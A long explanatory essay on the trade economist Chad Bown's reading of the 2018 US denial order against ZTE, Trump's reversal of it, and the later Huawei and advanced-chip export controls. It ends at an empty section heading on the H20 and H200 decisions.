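# Chad Bown on the 2018 ZTE denial order and later US chip controls

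## The ZTE denial order and its reversal, 2016 to 2018

In April 2018 the United States Department of Commerce imposed a seven-year ban on supplying American technology to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. President Donald Trump then intervened on its behalf, and by mid-July the department had lifted the ban in exchange for a new settlement. ZTE was among the first large Chinese companies the Trump administration subjected to export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods, software or technology abroad, or to named buyers. The trade economist Chad Bown discusses the episode in several works on how the United States uses such controls.

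Bown is a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. He started the podcast *Trade Talks* with the journalist Soumaya Keynes in 2017. He has served on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and as chief economist of the State Department under President Biden.

*Export Controls* (Bown 2020) gives an economist's reasons for studying these policies. When the export itself is the danger, a control can be the best policy available because it deals with the problem at its source. But it also reduces domestic firms' sales, leaving them less money for research, and a government can misuse it to gain at other countries' expense. A unilateral control, which other supplier countries don't match, may fail even on security grounds if the buyer can get the same technology elsewhere.

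### The Entity List and the denial order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on commercial and dual-use items, the second of which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations. According to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), they cover items leaving the United States, items of American origin wherever they are, and foreign goods containing more than a minimum amount of controlled American content. In some cases they also cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, under the foreign direct product rule.

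The Entity List is a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may sell items subject to US export rules only with a licence. BIS usually reviews licence applications under a policy of denial, according to its *Lists of Parties of Concern*. A denial order is a penalty that bars nearly all dealings with a named company in items subject to the same rules.

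A denial order is stricter than an Entity List entry, even one that covers every item under the regulations and carries a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence, as ZTE's 2016 entry did. Licences remain the ordinary way to trade with a listed company, and BIS can grant them as freely as it likes. Under a denial order, Covington noted, BIS may authorise a forbidden dealing only on written request and on an "exceptional basis". The order also bars the company itself from negotiating for, buying, using, reselling or financing the items in question. A supplier may not even service a wholly foreign machine that the company owns if the job requires an American part or program. Anyone who broke the order against ZTE, American or not, risked heavy fines and up to 20 years in prison.

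### The 2016 listing and the 2017 settlement

American investigators had been looking into ZTE since 2012, when press reports first alleged illegal conduct. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) describes what they found. Between 2010 and 2016, ZTE violated the US embargo on Iran by winning contracts and sales there worth hundreds of millions of dollars, for networks whose backbone was American equipment and software. It also made 283 shipments to North Korea that it knew to be illegal. A subpoena slowed the Iranian business for a time, but in November 2013, after a meeting of senior managers chaired by the then chief executive, ZTE made plans to resume it while the investigation continued.

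BIS put ZTE on the Entity List on 7 March 2016. It relied mainly on two internal ZTE documents, one of which described a scheme for sending controlled goods to Iran through shell companies. The listing had little time to take effect. According to Covington, BIS issued a temporary general licence on 24 March that allowed nearly all sales to ZTE Corporation and its affiliate ZTE Kangxun, and a year later it took both off the list. In the first months of 2016, a 13-member team inside ZTE was destroying records of the Iranian business and deleting its own emails every night.

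In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted a combined civil and criminal penalty of $1.19 billion, the largest the US government had ever levied in an export control case. BIS's share was $661 million. The Justice Department's fines and forfeiture came to about $430 million, and the Treasury's settlement to about $101 million. BIS suspended $300 million of its share for a seven-year probation, so ZTE had to pay $892 million at once. ZTE also agreed to a suspended seven-year denial order, which BIS could activate if the company broke any condition of the deal.

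### The false statements and the ban

ZTE's handling of staff discipline triggered the denial order, not a new shipment to Iran or North Korea. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had punished, or would soon punish, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proof on 2 February 2018. According to the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE's answers showed that it had sent no letters of reprimand until about a month after that request, and that all but one of the relevant employees had received their 2016 bonuses. Several of these employees had belonged to the team that destroyed evidence.

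ZTE admitted the statements were false but asked for time to finish an internal inquiry. It argued that it had no reason to risk a $300 million fine and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken reckless risks throughout the investigation, so the irrationality of this one proved little. BIS also considered collecting the suspended fine but rejected the idea because, if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, paying up to $300 million more was unlikely to. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the denial order in full, to run until 13 March 2025.

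Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross later said in a television interview that "the staff had recommended doing the milder one", the $300 million fine, and that he chose the ban because he wanted to change ZTE's behaviour. The interview was reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. Compliance Team Could Be Part of New ZTE Punishment* (2018). The law firm MassPoint PLLC, in *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*, took "the staff" to mean career lawyers and other professionals, which is a reasonable inference, though Ross did not use the word "career". The firm added that collecting the fine first would have kept the ban available for a later breach. The order itself shows no sign of this disagreement, and in it an acting assistant secretary presents the activation as his own decision.

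ZTE called the ban disproportionate. In a statement of 20 April, ZTE (2018) said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017, trained more than 65,000 employees and given its American monitor over 132,000 pages of documents. A company official told Reuters that ZTE had itself reported the disciplinary failure. ZTE did report it, but only a month after BIS had demanded the records.

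### What the order did to ZTE

Analysts estimated that American companies supplied 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's equipment, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. Stanton and Zhao (2018), in *SinoTech*, put the figure at up to a third. Much of what ZTE bought in America was essential to its products, so these figures don't fully show its dependence. The South China Morning Post's *China's 5G expansion plans threatened* cited a brokerage's finding that ZTE's baseband and radio chips (the parts that process and transmit a signal), its storage systems and most of its optical components came from the United States. A consultancy cited in The Express Tribune's *ZTE tells suppliers China trade row may be factor in US ban* estimated that 65 percent of ZTE's phones contained Qualcomm chips. ZTE also used software from Microsoft and Oracle, and its phones ran Google's services.

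ZTE could not switch to simpler American parts either. The order covered even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to a law firm's alert, *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*. The company could still buy goods wholly outside US jurisdiction, but it would have had to rebuild its products around them. It also had trouble maintaining equipment already in use on networks that, by its own figures, served 300 million people in Indonesia and 100 million in India.

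On 9 May 2018, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased" (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). The company, which employed some 70,000 people, said it still had enough cash and was talking to American officials about changing or reversing the order.

The ban also hurt American suppliers. ZTE had paid more than $2.3 billion to 211 American exporters in 2017, including over $100 million each to Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel and Texas Instruments. Smaller suppliers were more exposed. Oclaro, which makes optical components, had earned 18 percent of its revenue from ZTE in its 2017 fiscal year. Freifeld, Stecklow and colleagues (2018) reported in *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens* that Oclaro's shares fell 14 percent on news of the ban.

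### Trump's intervention

The order came during a trade dispute in which Washington was threatening tariffs on Chinese goods. When Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin led a delegation to Beijing in early May, Chinese officials asked the United States to reassess the ZTE ban and provide relief from the tariffs. Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 8 May. On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that they were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". He wrote "Too many jobs in China lost" and said he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), he did this against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials.

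Trump tied the relief to a trade deal, although Commerce had insisted from the start that the ban had nothing to do with trade. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the ban as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". On 14 May, Ross was still calling it "an enforcement action separate from trade", as quoted in Caixin Global's *U.S. Eyes 'Alternative Remedies' for China's ZTE* (2018). But in a second tweet, which Stanton and Zhao quote, Trump said the relief was "reflective of a larger trade deal" and of his personal relationship with Xi.

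Press reports at the time also linked relief for ZTE to the trade talks. Reuters reported that Beijing had refused to continue the talks until Washington eased the ban, and the Wall Street Journal reported that China would drop its threatened tariffs on American farm goods in return. The day after Trump's first tweet, China's commerce ministry restarted its review of Qualcomm's purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, a deal it had signalled doubts about just after the ban. A Chinese delegation under Vice Premier Liu He arrived in Washington on 15 May. The exact terms of any bargain rest on unnamed sources, but Trump himself stated the link, which is central to Bown's reading of the case.

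### The replacement settlement

Ross announced a deal on 7 June, and BIS formally approved it the next day. The table compares its main terms with those of the 2017 settlement.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS civil penalty | $661 million | $1.761 billion, counting $361 million already paid in 2017 |
| Suspended part | $300 million | $400 million, in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
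| Oversight | Audits by an outside consultant | Compliance team that BIS selects and that answers to BIS, for ten years |
| Management | Dismissal of four senior executives | Replacement of the entire board and senior leadership |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE had to pay $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow, which BIS could take if the company broke the terms again. The headline figure of $1.4 billion therefore overstates the new money, but the penalty was still much heavier than the $300 million Ross's staff had recommended in April. The compliance team also gave BIS a view inside the company that it had lacked when ZTE sent its false letters. Ross warned, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

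ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and completed the escrow deposit in July. BIS lifted the denial order on 13 July 2018, just under three months after activating it. In *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), the U.S. Department of Commerce described the terms as the harshest penalties and strictest compliance measures ever imposed in such a case.

### Opposition in Congress

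Senators of both parties attacked the settlement as soon as Ross announced it. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, said in a statement that the administration was letting ZTE spy on Americans and sell their technology to North Korea and Iran for "a tiny fraction of its revenue" (MPR News, 2018). Marco Rubio, a Republican from Florida, saw the case more broadly as "an opportunity to impose a real cost on China" for its conduct in general. MassPoint objected that arguments of this kind confused a penalty for one company's offences with policy towards a whole country. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to Trump's tweets, since he was trading away a legal penalty for the same kind of diplomatic reasons that led some of his critics to want to keep it.

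Congress tried to stop the president from reversing the ban. In May a House committee approved language in a spending bill to block the reversal, and a Senate committee made a similar move. By July the dispute had moved to the annual defence bill. Shane, Brown and colleagues (2018) explained in *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* that the Senate's version would force Commerce to reinstate the denial order unless the president made a certification. The House version would not reinstate the order but would put broader limits on federal purchases of ZTE equipment. The defence act became law on 13 August, and the ban did not return. That month the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced its choice of the special compliance coordinator whom ZTE had to retain under the June agreement.

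## How Bown read the episode, 2018 to 2020

Five days after Trump's first tweet about ZTE, Keynes and Bown discussed the case with Yuan Yang of the Financial Times on *Trade Talks*. They covered ZTE's supply chain, the jobs at stake in China and the United States, the trade negotiations, and Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial policy for ten advanced sectors. Industrial policy is government support to build up chosen domestic industries, such as chipmaking. Bown returned to most of these subjects two years later in *Export Controls*, his working paper of May 2020.

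Bown spends one paragraph of that paper on the ZTE ban and its reversal and one on Huawei, a larger Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in May 2019. He then discusses the effects of both actions together. He says Trump turned a legal penalty into a bargaining chip. In his account, the actions against ZTE and Huawei made the two companies and the Chinese government more aware of how much they depended on American chips and software, which may have led Beijing to a more aggressive industrial policy. The actions also immediately hurt some American suppliers. Bown doesn't say whether Commerce should have kept the ban, and he leaves the security assessment of particular technologies to others.

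### A penalty in the trade talks

According to Bown, people saw the 2017 settlement as "relatively routine and apolitical". That began to change with the denial order, and then Trump, "in a surprising move", brought the controls directly into his negotiations with Xi. Earlier in the paper, Bown objects more generally that the president had "politicized typically bureaucratic and legal export control decisions". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by WBUR (2018), reported that the tweet also surprised many in Trump's inner circle and that agencies had not discussed the policy beforehand.

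Bown argues more broadly that controls need the support of other supplier countries, which are less willing to give it if they suspect one another of citing national security for political or commercial gain. He doesn't apply this point to ZTE, but it seems to fit, because an ally that had just watched the president offer to trade away a penalty had reason to wonder whether the next control was also negotiable.

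The political scientist Henry Farrell made a related argument at the time in *Trump’s U-turn on Chinese mega-firm ZTE damages U.S. power and credibility*. On the day of the tweet, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, was warning European companies that they could face sanctions for dealing with Iran. The United States was threatening its allies over business with Iran while offering relief to a Chinese company that had admitted doing such business. Farrell thought this unpredictability endangered both US sanctions and the American financial system's central global role, which gives those sanctions much of their force.

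Other critics objected to the damage at home. Thirty-two Democratic senators wrote that national security "must not be used as a bargaining chip", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Bipartisan outcry ensues over use of ZTE as trade chip*. Econbrowser's *Mr. Trump’s Faux National Security-based Trade Policy* asked why the country needed formal processes if the president was going to discard their decisions. Brookings pointed to an awkward inconsistency, since much of the American complaint about China was that it lacked regulatory and legal transparency.

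There was also a serious case for the reversal. In *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the ban could not kill ZTE because Beijing would keep the company afloat with loans or subsidies until it found other suppliers. He also thought it would do little against espionage, since the United States had already shut ZTE and Huawei out of its telecoms networks. Chinese ministers had said there would be no trade talks without relief for ZTE, and Washington had waived export sanctions before when it judged that doing so served the national interest. Lewis advised the US government to take ZTE's $1 billion and use the concession as leverage, first to win Chinese approval of Qualcomm's purchase of NXP.

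Lewis is probably right that Beijing would have kept ZTE solvent, but solvency would not have given it chips. The argument from leverage also did badly in practice. Nicholas Lardy, Bown's colleague at the Peterson Institute, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that easing up on ZTE would probably make an outcome without tariffs more likely. The United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods that July anyway. Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (2020) lists China's failure to approve the NXP takeover among the events of 2018.

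The reversal is better defended as enforcement than as part of a bargain. In *ZTE Sanctions* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, called the new fine and compliance team "completely appropriate" and said that using export control law to put a company out of business would have been unprecedented. But ITIF also thought the administration had got "little or nothing" on trade in return for the reversal. Commerce could have reached the same settlement purely as an enforcement matter, and much of the criticism from Bown and others would then not have applied.

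### Why losing some components can stop production

American companies supplied only a minority of ZTE's components, so it may seem odd that the ban stopped nearly all of its main operations. The reason is that components are complements. A base station needs its processor, its radio chip, its memory and its power supply, and extra power supplies don't make up for a missing processor. If each unit needs one of every part, the number of units a factory can finish equals the smallest of its stocks:

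output = min(stock of part 1, stock of part 2, …, stock of part *n*)

Output stops once any one of these stocks runs out, however cheap the missing part is. A supplier's share of the parts bill is therefore a poor guide to how much the buyer would lose without that supplier.

The buyer would next look for a substitute, but at the time China could rarely provide one at the high end. A Chinese industry researcher cited in Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) said that China imported as much as 95 percent of the advanced processors, reprogrammable chips and chip design software it used. Chinese processors were 30 to 50 percent as efficient as Intel's. In manufacturing, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was at least five to ten years behind its foreign rivals.

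Suppliers in other countries might have provided some parts, but sources differ on how viable they were. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* states that ZTE had no viable alternative because international telecoms standards specified many American chips. In 2018, Lewis thought there were alternatives to Qualcomm's phone chips, though inferior ones. The availability of alternatives would have mattered over several years, but it mattered much less over the four weeks in which ZTE came to a halt, because changing a chip generally requires a new circuit board, new software and new testing, and a company must keep paying its staff in the meantime.

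ITIF's *Backfire* puts American companies' share of Huawei's expenses in 2019 at about a third, which is close to the estimates for ZTE. Huawei nevertheless kept operating after its own listing and could manage without American supplies for much longer than ZTE. It had large stocks and its own chip designers, and it faced a looser control at first.

### Why a withdrawn threat still gives a reason to diversify

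Bown attributes the new awareness in China to the controls themselves "and threats of more". The fear of a cut-off, he suggests, could have been enough to make a company look for other suppliers sooner. He doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it resembles a decision to buy insurance. Suppose that a cut-off would cost a company *L*, that the company puts the probability of one at *p*, and that a second source of supply would cost *C* and prevent the loss. The second source is worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With a possible loss of $10 billion and a cost of $300 million, a company that sees a 1 percent chance of a cut-off expects to lose $100 million and will save its money. At 10 percent the expected loss is $1 billion, and the second source is a bargain. (These figures are only an illustration.)

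The ZTE ban gave Chinese companies reason to raise their estimates of both *p* and *L*. Washington had shown that it would cut off a major company, and ZTE had stopped operating within a month. The reversal restored ZTE's chip supply but gave Chinese companies little reason to lower either estimate. ZTE remained under a suspended denial order for ten years, other Chinese companies had received no promises, and the relief had depended on one president's wish for a deal. The reversal also gave buyers time to prepare. They could keep buying and stockpiling American parts while using normal sales to pay for the search for substitutes, which a company under a ban has to find in a crisis.

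Others had made the dependence argument before Bown. In June 2018, ITIF wrote that "even threatening" to cut off ZTE proved to the Chinese government how vulnerable it was, and that Beijing had already sped up its efforts to replace imported technology. Lewis had predicted this in April, a few days after the order, in CSIS's *ZTE and Building America's Competitors*. He cited as precedent the Clinton administration's decision to treat commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. After that decision, a satellite worth many millions of dollars needed an American licence if it contained a single $12 American part. European companies began looking for replacements almost at once, and within a few years they were advertising satellites free of American components. The parallel is imperfect, since the satellite rule stayed in force and Europe had capable suppliers, but it shows buyers redesigning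 whole products to escape a control on small parts.

China began reacting to the ban before Trump had said anything about relief. In April, Farrell reported in *Trump doesn’t like China’s economic nationalism* that people in China were treating the ban as a political and economic "earthquake" and that the government was already organising a national strategy to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. *In the Face of Adversity* (2018), published in the state magazine Beijing Review on 28 April, similarly said that the ban had "awakened China to a harsh reality". Because the order itself set off this reaction, keeping it in place would not have avoided the cost that Bown describes and might well have increased it.

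### How much the episode changed Chinese policy

Bown makes this point about ZTE and Huawei together and offers no separate evidence for ZTE. He also hedges it, writing that a more aggressive industrial policy "may have been" an unintended consequence of American actions and that Beijing "perhaps" added to its already considerable support for chipmakers. Testing the claim for ZTE alone requires looking mainly at what changed between April 2018 and Huawei's listing in May 2019.

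CSIS goes much further than Bown. After the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, CSIS called April 2018 the "decisive moment" for Chinese leaders' chip strategy. Several pieces of its evidence date from later in 2018. In July, the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended critically on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. In November, Xi said that unilateralism and protectionism were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". State media removed the word "self-reliance" from their international editions, which suggests that the speech was not just a show for foreigners.

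Other evidence comes from speeches that mention ZTE or closely followed the ban. Schrader (2018), in *UK, Japan Companies Help China to Counter US's Tech Leverage*, notes that Xi spoke about technological independence at the Three Gorges Dam on 26 April, ten days after the ban became public. DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018) reports that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior Chinese legislators that the ban on ZTE "fully demonstrates the importance" of technologies that China controls itself. Speeches like these show that ZTE had become a standard argument for self-sufficiency. They are weaker evidence that the ban changed anyone's mind, because officials who already wanted more money for chips had good reason to cite it.

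The evidence from spending is mixed. CSIS says the central government's main chip investment fund, which began in 2014 with $21 billion, received another $35 billion in 2019. But Firstpost reported in April 2018 that the fund had closed a new round of about $32 billion the month before, which would have been before the ban. Caixin Global described a round as still in progress in July, so it isn't clear how much had been raised by then, but the increase doesn't look like a response to ZTE. Changes in how the money was used are stronger evidence of an effect. Firstpost's sources said that after the ZTE case the fund would put more into domestic chip design, rather than areas such as financing overseas deals. CSIS found that subsidies moved away from the most profitable projects and towards replacing foreign technology, and that Chinese companies bought far more chips and equipment than they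 currently needed.

The long history of Chinese chip policy is evidence against the ZTE denial order having had a large effect. The timeline in Bown's December 2020 paper begins with China's 2014 national chip plan and Made in China 2025, and he writes that both make clear the aim of raising the domestic share of the chips China uses. Caixin Global traces state support for the industry back to 2000. Bown's paper also dates the expanding series of American chip controls from 2019, and it mentions ZTE only in a footnote and in the timeline, which misdates the denial order to March 2018.

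Huawei had started preparing long before the ZTE ban. ITIF dates the effort to 2012, when a report by the House intelligence committee warned about the company's ties to the Chinese military. Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had produced at least 120 designs by that year, and work that later fed into Huawei's own operating system began around 2013 or 2014. The day after the 2019 listing, HiSilicon's chief executive wrote that the company had been preparing a "spare tire". Some of this may have been ordinary expansion, which ITIF allows could also explain Huawei's heavy research spending. Huawei's stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, rose by more than 86 percent from 2017 to 2018, which could be a reaction to the ZTE ban. But ITIF links the increase to a series of American moves against Huawei itself that began in late 2017.

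This evidence is still consistent with a more modest version of the claim. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the ZTE and Huawei controls a "landmark" for Chinese national security policymakers. It says self-sufficiency in chips was already a top industrial goal by 2015 and became a top national security goal too after 2018. That would explain why the subsidies changed direction even if their growth was already under way. CSIS also names other causes, including the tariffs, the controls on Huawei and the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, and the Dutch government's refusal to let China buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Nobody has shown how much of the change was due to ZTE, so Bown's "may" seems about right for ZTE on its own.

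### Costs to American suppliers

Bown's evidence for immediate costs is that the share prices of Qualcomm, Acacia Communications (a maker of optical components) and other American companies fell when investors learned that ZTE might have to stop buying from them. These falls reflect the losses investors expected. Commerce lifted the seven-year ban within three months, so suppliers probably lost much less in sales than they would have if it had run its full term. Any lasting cost would come later, as Chinese customers found other sources.

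Bown uses a March 2020 study by the Boston Consulting Group to describe how such losses could build on themselves. If American chipmakers lose Chinese customers, they have less to spend on developing the next generation of chips, so their chips become less competitive and they lose more customers. BCG estimated the possible loss at tens of billions of dollars a year. The study is poor evidence about ZTE because it concerned the much broader controls that Washington was considering in 2020, and the American chip industry's trade association had commissioned it. But the mechanism would apply to any supplier that relied heavily on one banned buyer.

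Some observers thought the government could have spared the suppliers altogether. Douglas Fuller, an expert on Chinese technology policy, said in WRVO's *As U.S.-China Trade Talks Begin, ZTE Is In The Spotlight* that the government could have taken smarter action without hurting American producers or pushing China further towards replacing imports. Lewis proposed in April 2018 that Commerce impose large additional fines and leave the supply of parts alone. BIS had rejected a fine alone when it imposed the ban, but the June settlement was close to Lewis's proposal because it let American suppliers sell to ZTE again.

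## Huawei and AI chips after ZTE, 2018 to 2026

### The Export Control Reform Act

The defence act of August 2018 passed with 87 votes in the Senate and 351 in the House. It did not restore the ZTE ban, but it contained the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS now controls exports of commercial and dual-use items. The previous export control statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept the rules in force through annual executive orders. In his May 2020 paper, Bown describes the reform as a separate process that was under way during the ZTE dispute, and he doesn't suggest that the dispute caused it.

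Much of the act wrote existing practice into law. But Congress also told BIS to control "emerging and foundational technologies" vital to national security and left the administration to decide which ones those were. BIS suggested 14 categories, including AI, microprocessors, quantum computing and 3D printing. In January 2020 it announced a control on one kind of AI software, used with satellite imagery. Bown thought this control looked narrow but asked whether it was just a start. He worried that companies would put off research and investment until they knew which foreign sales they might lose.

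He also stressed the act's provision on unilateral controls, which he summarized as saying that the administration should drop a new control if it failed to get other countries to adopt it within three years. The passage he quotes in a footnote is weaker. It requires the Secretary of State to propose the control to the relevant international body, but if that body hasn't adopted it after three years, the head of the agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant" continuing alone. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, published in 2026, reads the act almost the opposite way, as a mandate for BIS to take swift unilateral action. It adds that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of dual-use items, produced far fewer new controls after the act passed. BIS's next actions fit the CSIS reading better.

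### Why the Huawei listing fell short

In January 2019 the Justice Department indicted Huawei for stealing American technology, laundering money and helping Iran avoid sanctions. Huawei denied the charges. In his December 2020 paper on the chip industry, Bown calls the indictment the "legal hook" for export controls whose purpose was instead to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G mobile networks. American officials feared that Chinese law could force Huawei to hand over data passing through its equipment. They also feared that hackers could exploit the equipment's poor engineering, which a British oversight board criticised in 2019.

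The Commerce Department added Huawei and its affiliates to the Entity List in May and August 2019. It hoped to deprive Huawei of the chips it needed for 5G base stations and leave the market to Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Huawei held 27.5 percent of that market in 2019, slightly less than Ericsson, and no large American company competed in it.

Bown thinks the listing was potentially both too broad and too narrow. It covered chips for Huawei's phones, which made up a fifth of the world market, although the security worry was mainly about base stations. It also did little about chips made outside the United States. American companies such as Qualcomm and Nvidia design chips but pay others to make them, often the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. Huawei could keep buying chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, and it could buy from Samsung in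 South Korea. Chips exported from the United States were only 5 percent of China's chip imports.

Bown also cites a July 2020 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. The group found that a competitive 5G network needs more than 50 critical kinds of chip, and that only three might be hard to get outside the United States. Even for those three, alternatives were in use or under development, especially at Huawei's HiSilicon.

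This finding can be true even though ZTE stopped its main operations within four weeks of losing American parts. ZTE had no time to redesign its products around foreign chips, while by July 2020 Huawei had had more than a year since its listing, on top of its earlier preparations. Still, the association was lobbying against the controls and had a reason to stress how easily Huawei could replace its members' products.

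### TSMC's choice

In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed much of the gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American equipment or design software. Three California companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, held over 40 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. By one estimate, three other American companies supplied 85 percent of chip design software. A foreign chipmaker that wanted to keep using these products had to stop selling to Huawei.

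Trump had seemed to oppose this kind of control three months earlier. On 18 February 2020, after press reports that it was coming, he complained on Twitter about "the always used National Security excuse" and said he wanted to make it easy to do business with the United States. In the ZTE case, a presidential tweet had led to a settlement within weeks, but this time the department went ahead with the rule and tightened it further in August.

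Bown had worked through the choice facing TSMC while the rule was still a proposal. TSMC could keep its access to American equipment and give up sales to Huawei of chips made with it, or it could keep Huawei and buy its equipment from South Korea, Japan or elsewhere. His reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. If *H* is what the Huawei business is worth to the chipmaker and *R* is what it would cost to replace the American equipment, the chipmaker gives up Huawei when

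*R* > *H*

Washington was betting that this would hold, but *R* can change. Suppose, using invented figures, that Huawei's business is worth $5 billion to a chipmaker and that replacing its American tools would cost $20 billion. The chipmaker drops Huawei. If foreign toolmakers then improve their products until the switch costs $4 billion, the chipmaker drops the American tools instead. American toolmakers lose sales, and Washington loses its leverage. Bown proposed that other countries apply the same control. If Japan and South Korea also stopped their toolmakers from supplying any chipmaker that sold to Huawei, TSMC would gain nothing by switching to their tools.

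The Boston Consulting Group study that Bown used assumed that many foreign companies would choose China, leading to a spiral of lost sales and shrinking research budgets. Early results looked better for Washington. In November 2020 Huawei announced plans to sell part of its phone business, which Bown took as an implicit admission that the controls were having some effect. The toolmakers' trade association reported that the May rule had cost $17 million in sales to companies unrelated to Huawei. This was far less than the tens of billions a year in the study, but it covered only the first few months and one part of the industry. The association was more worried that foreign customers would start redesigning their factories to avoid American technology, which would take years to show up in sales.

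### Bown's case for allied controls

By the end of 2020, Bown had almost stopped writing about ZTE. His December paper mentions it only in passing, and his two Foreign Affairs articles, from 2021 and 2023, don't mention it at all.

This seems to follow from a change of subject. In May 2020 Bown was partly asking how a president might misuse export controls, and ZTE was his best example. In the later work he mostly asks whether controls succeed when other countries can sell the same goods. The ZTE case offers little evidence on that question, because Trump had the ban reversed before anyone could see how well foreign suppliers would fill the gap.

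In *The Missing Chips* (2021), Bown wrote that controls imposed by the United States alone were "bound to flop". Huawei could replace American chips in its 5G equipment with Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese or European ones, so the 2019 controls hurt American companies without removing the threat. He also did not expect the 2020 rule to last. Foreign chipmakers would look for other equipment, and elected leaders in allied countries would face pressure at home if they let Washington impose large costs on their companies. European companies were already accusing the Trump administration of designing the controls to help their American competitors.

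He had hedged about China's reaction in May 2020, but he now wrote that China "threw even more money" at its chipmakers, and he linked this to the controls on Huawei and its suppliers. He said that Chinese buyers who feared further controls had also hoarded chips, adding to that year's worldwide shortage.

Bown proposed instead that the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment adopt a common policy. They would agree on the threat, and each would enforce the limits on its own companies. He thought the limits should be stricter but cover fewer technologies, because trying to control every technology would probably fail to control any. The allies would also fund joint research to offset some of the revenue their companies lost in China. He accepted that Beijing would probably respond by trying harder to do without Western technology.

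On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much wider controls on advanced chips and on the equipment and services that Chinese companies needed to make them. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, expected these controls to have an effect but judged them insufficient because they were unilateral. Three months after the US imposed them, the Dutch and Japanese governments had still not agreed to join. Until they did, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could sell China the equipment that American companies had stopped selling.

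He was harsher about Trump's first term, when officials pursued conflicting policies. In 2019 and 2020 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China while Trump's trade representative asked Beijing to buy more of both under the Phase One trade agreement. China's purchases rose in 2020, though Bown had earlier attributed this mainly to stockpiling ahead of further controls. He called Biden's approach "at least coherent" because new subsidised chip factories in the United States, Japan and Europe would buy some of the equipment that toolmakers could no longer sell to China.

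The Cold War history in the same article shows that export controls agreed among allies can also fail, even against a common enemy. The United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s the allies suspected Washington of drawing up the lists to suit American companies, and few of them enforced the rules properly. In 1987 it emerged that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had helped the Soviet navy make submarine propellers that were much harder to detect.

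Events since 2023 have also complicated Bown's argument. According to CSIS, BIS asserted authority over chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The United States thus got allied controls partly by the extraterritorial methods that Bown considered unsustainable. He may still be right about the long run, since an ally that joins under pressure has less reason to enforce the rules strictly.

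Bown wrote *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024) with Dan Wang, a fellow at Yale Law School's China centre. They list export controls, investment screening and merger reviews among the tools that governments now use for industrial policy, alongside the older subsidies and tariffs. They also include the future use of chips in AI, weapons and surveillance among the issues that go beyond ordinary competition for markets.

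### The H20 and H200 decisions

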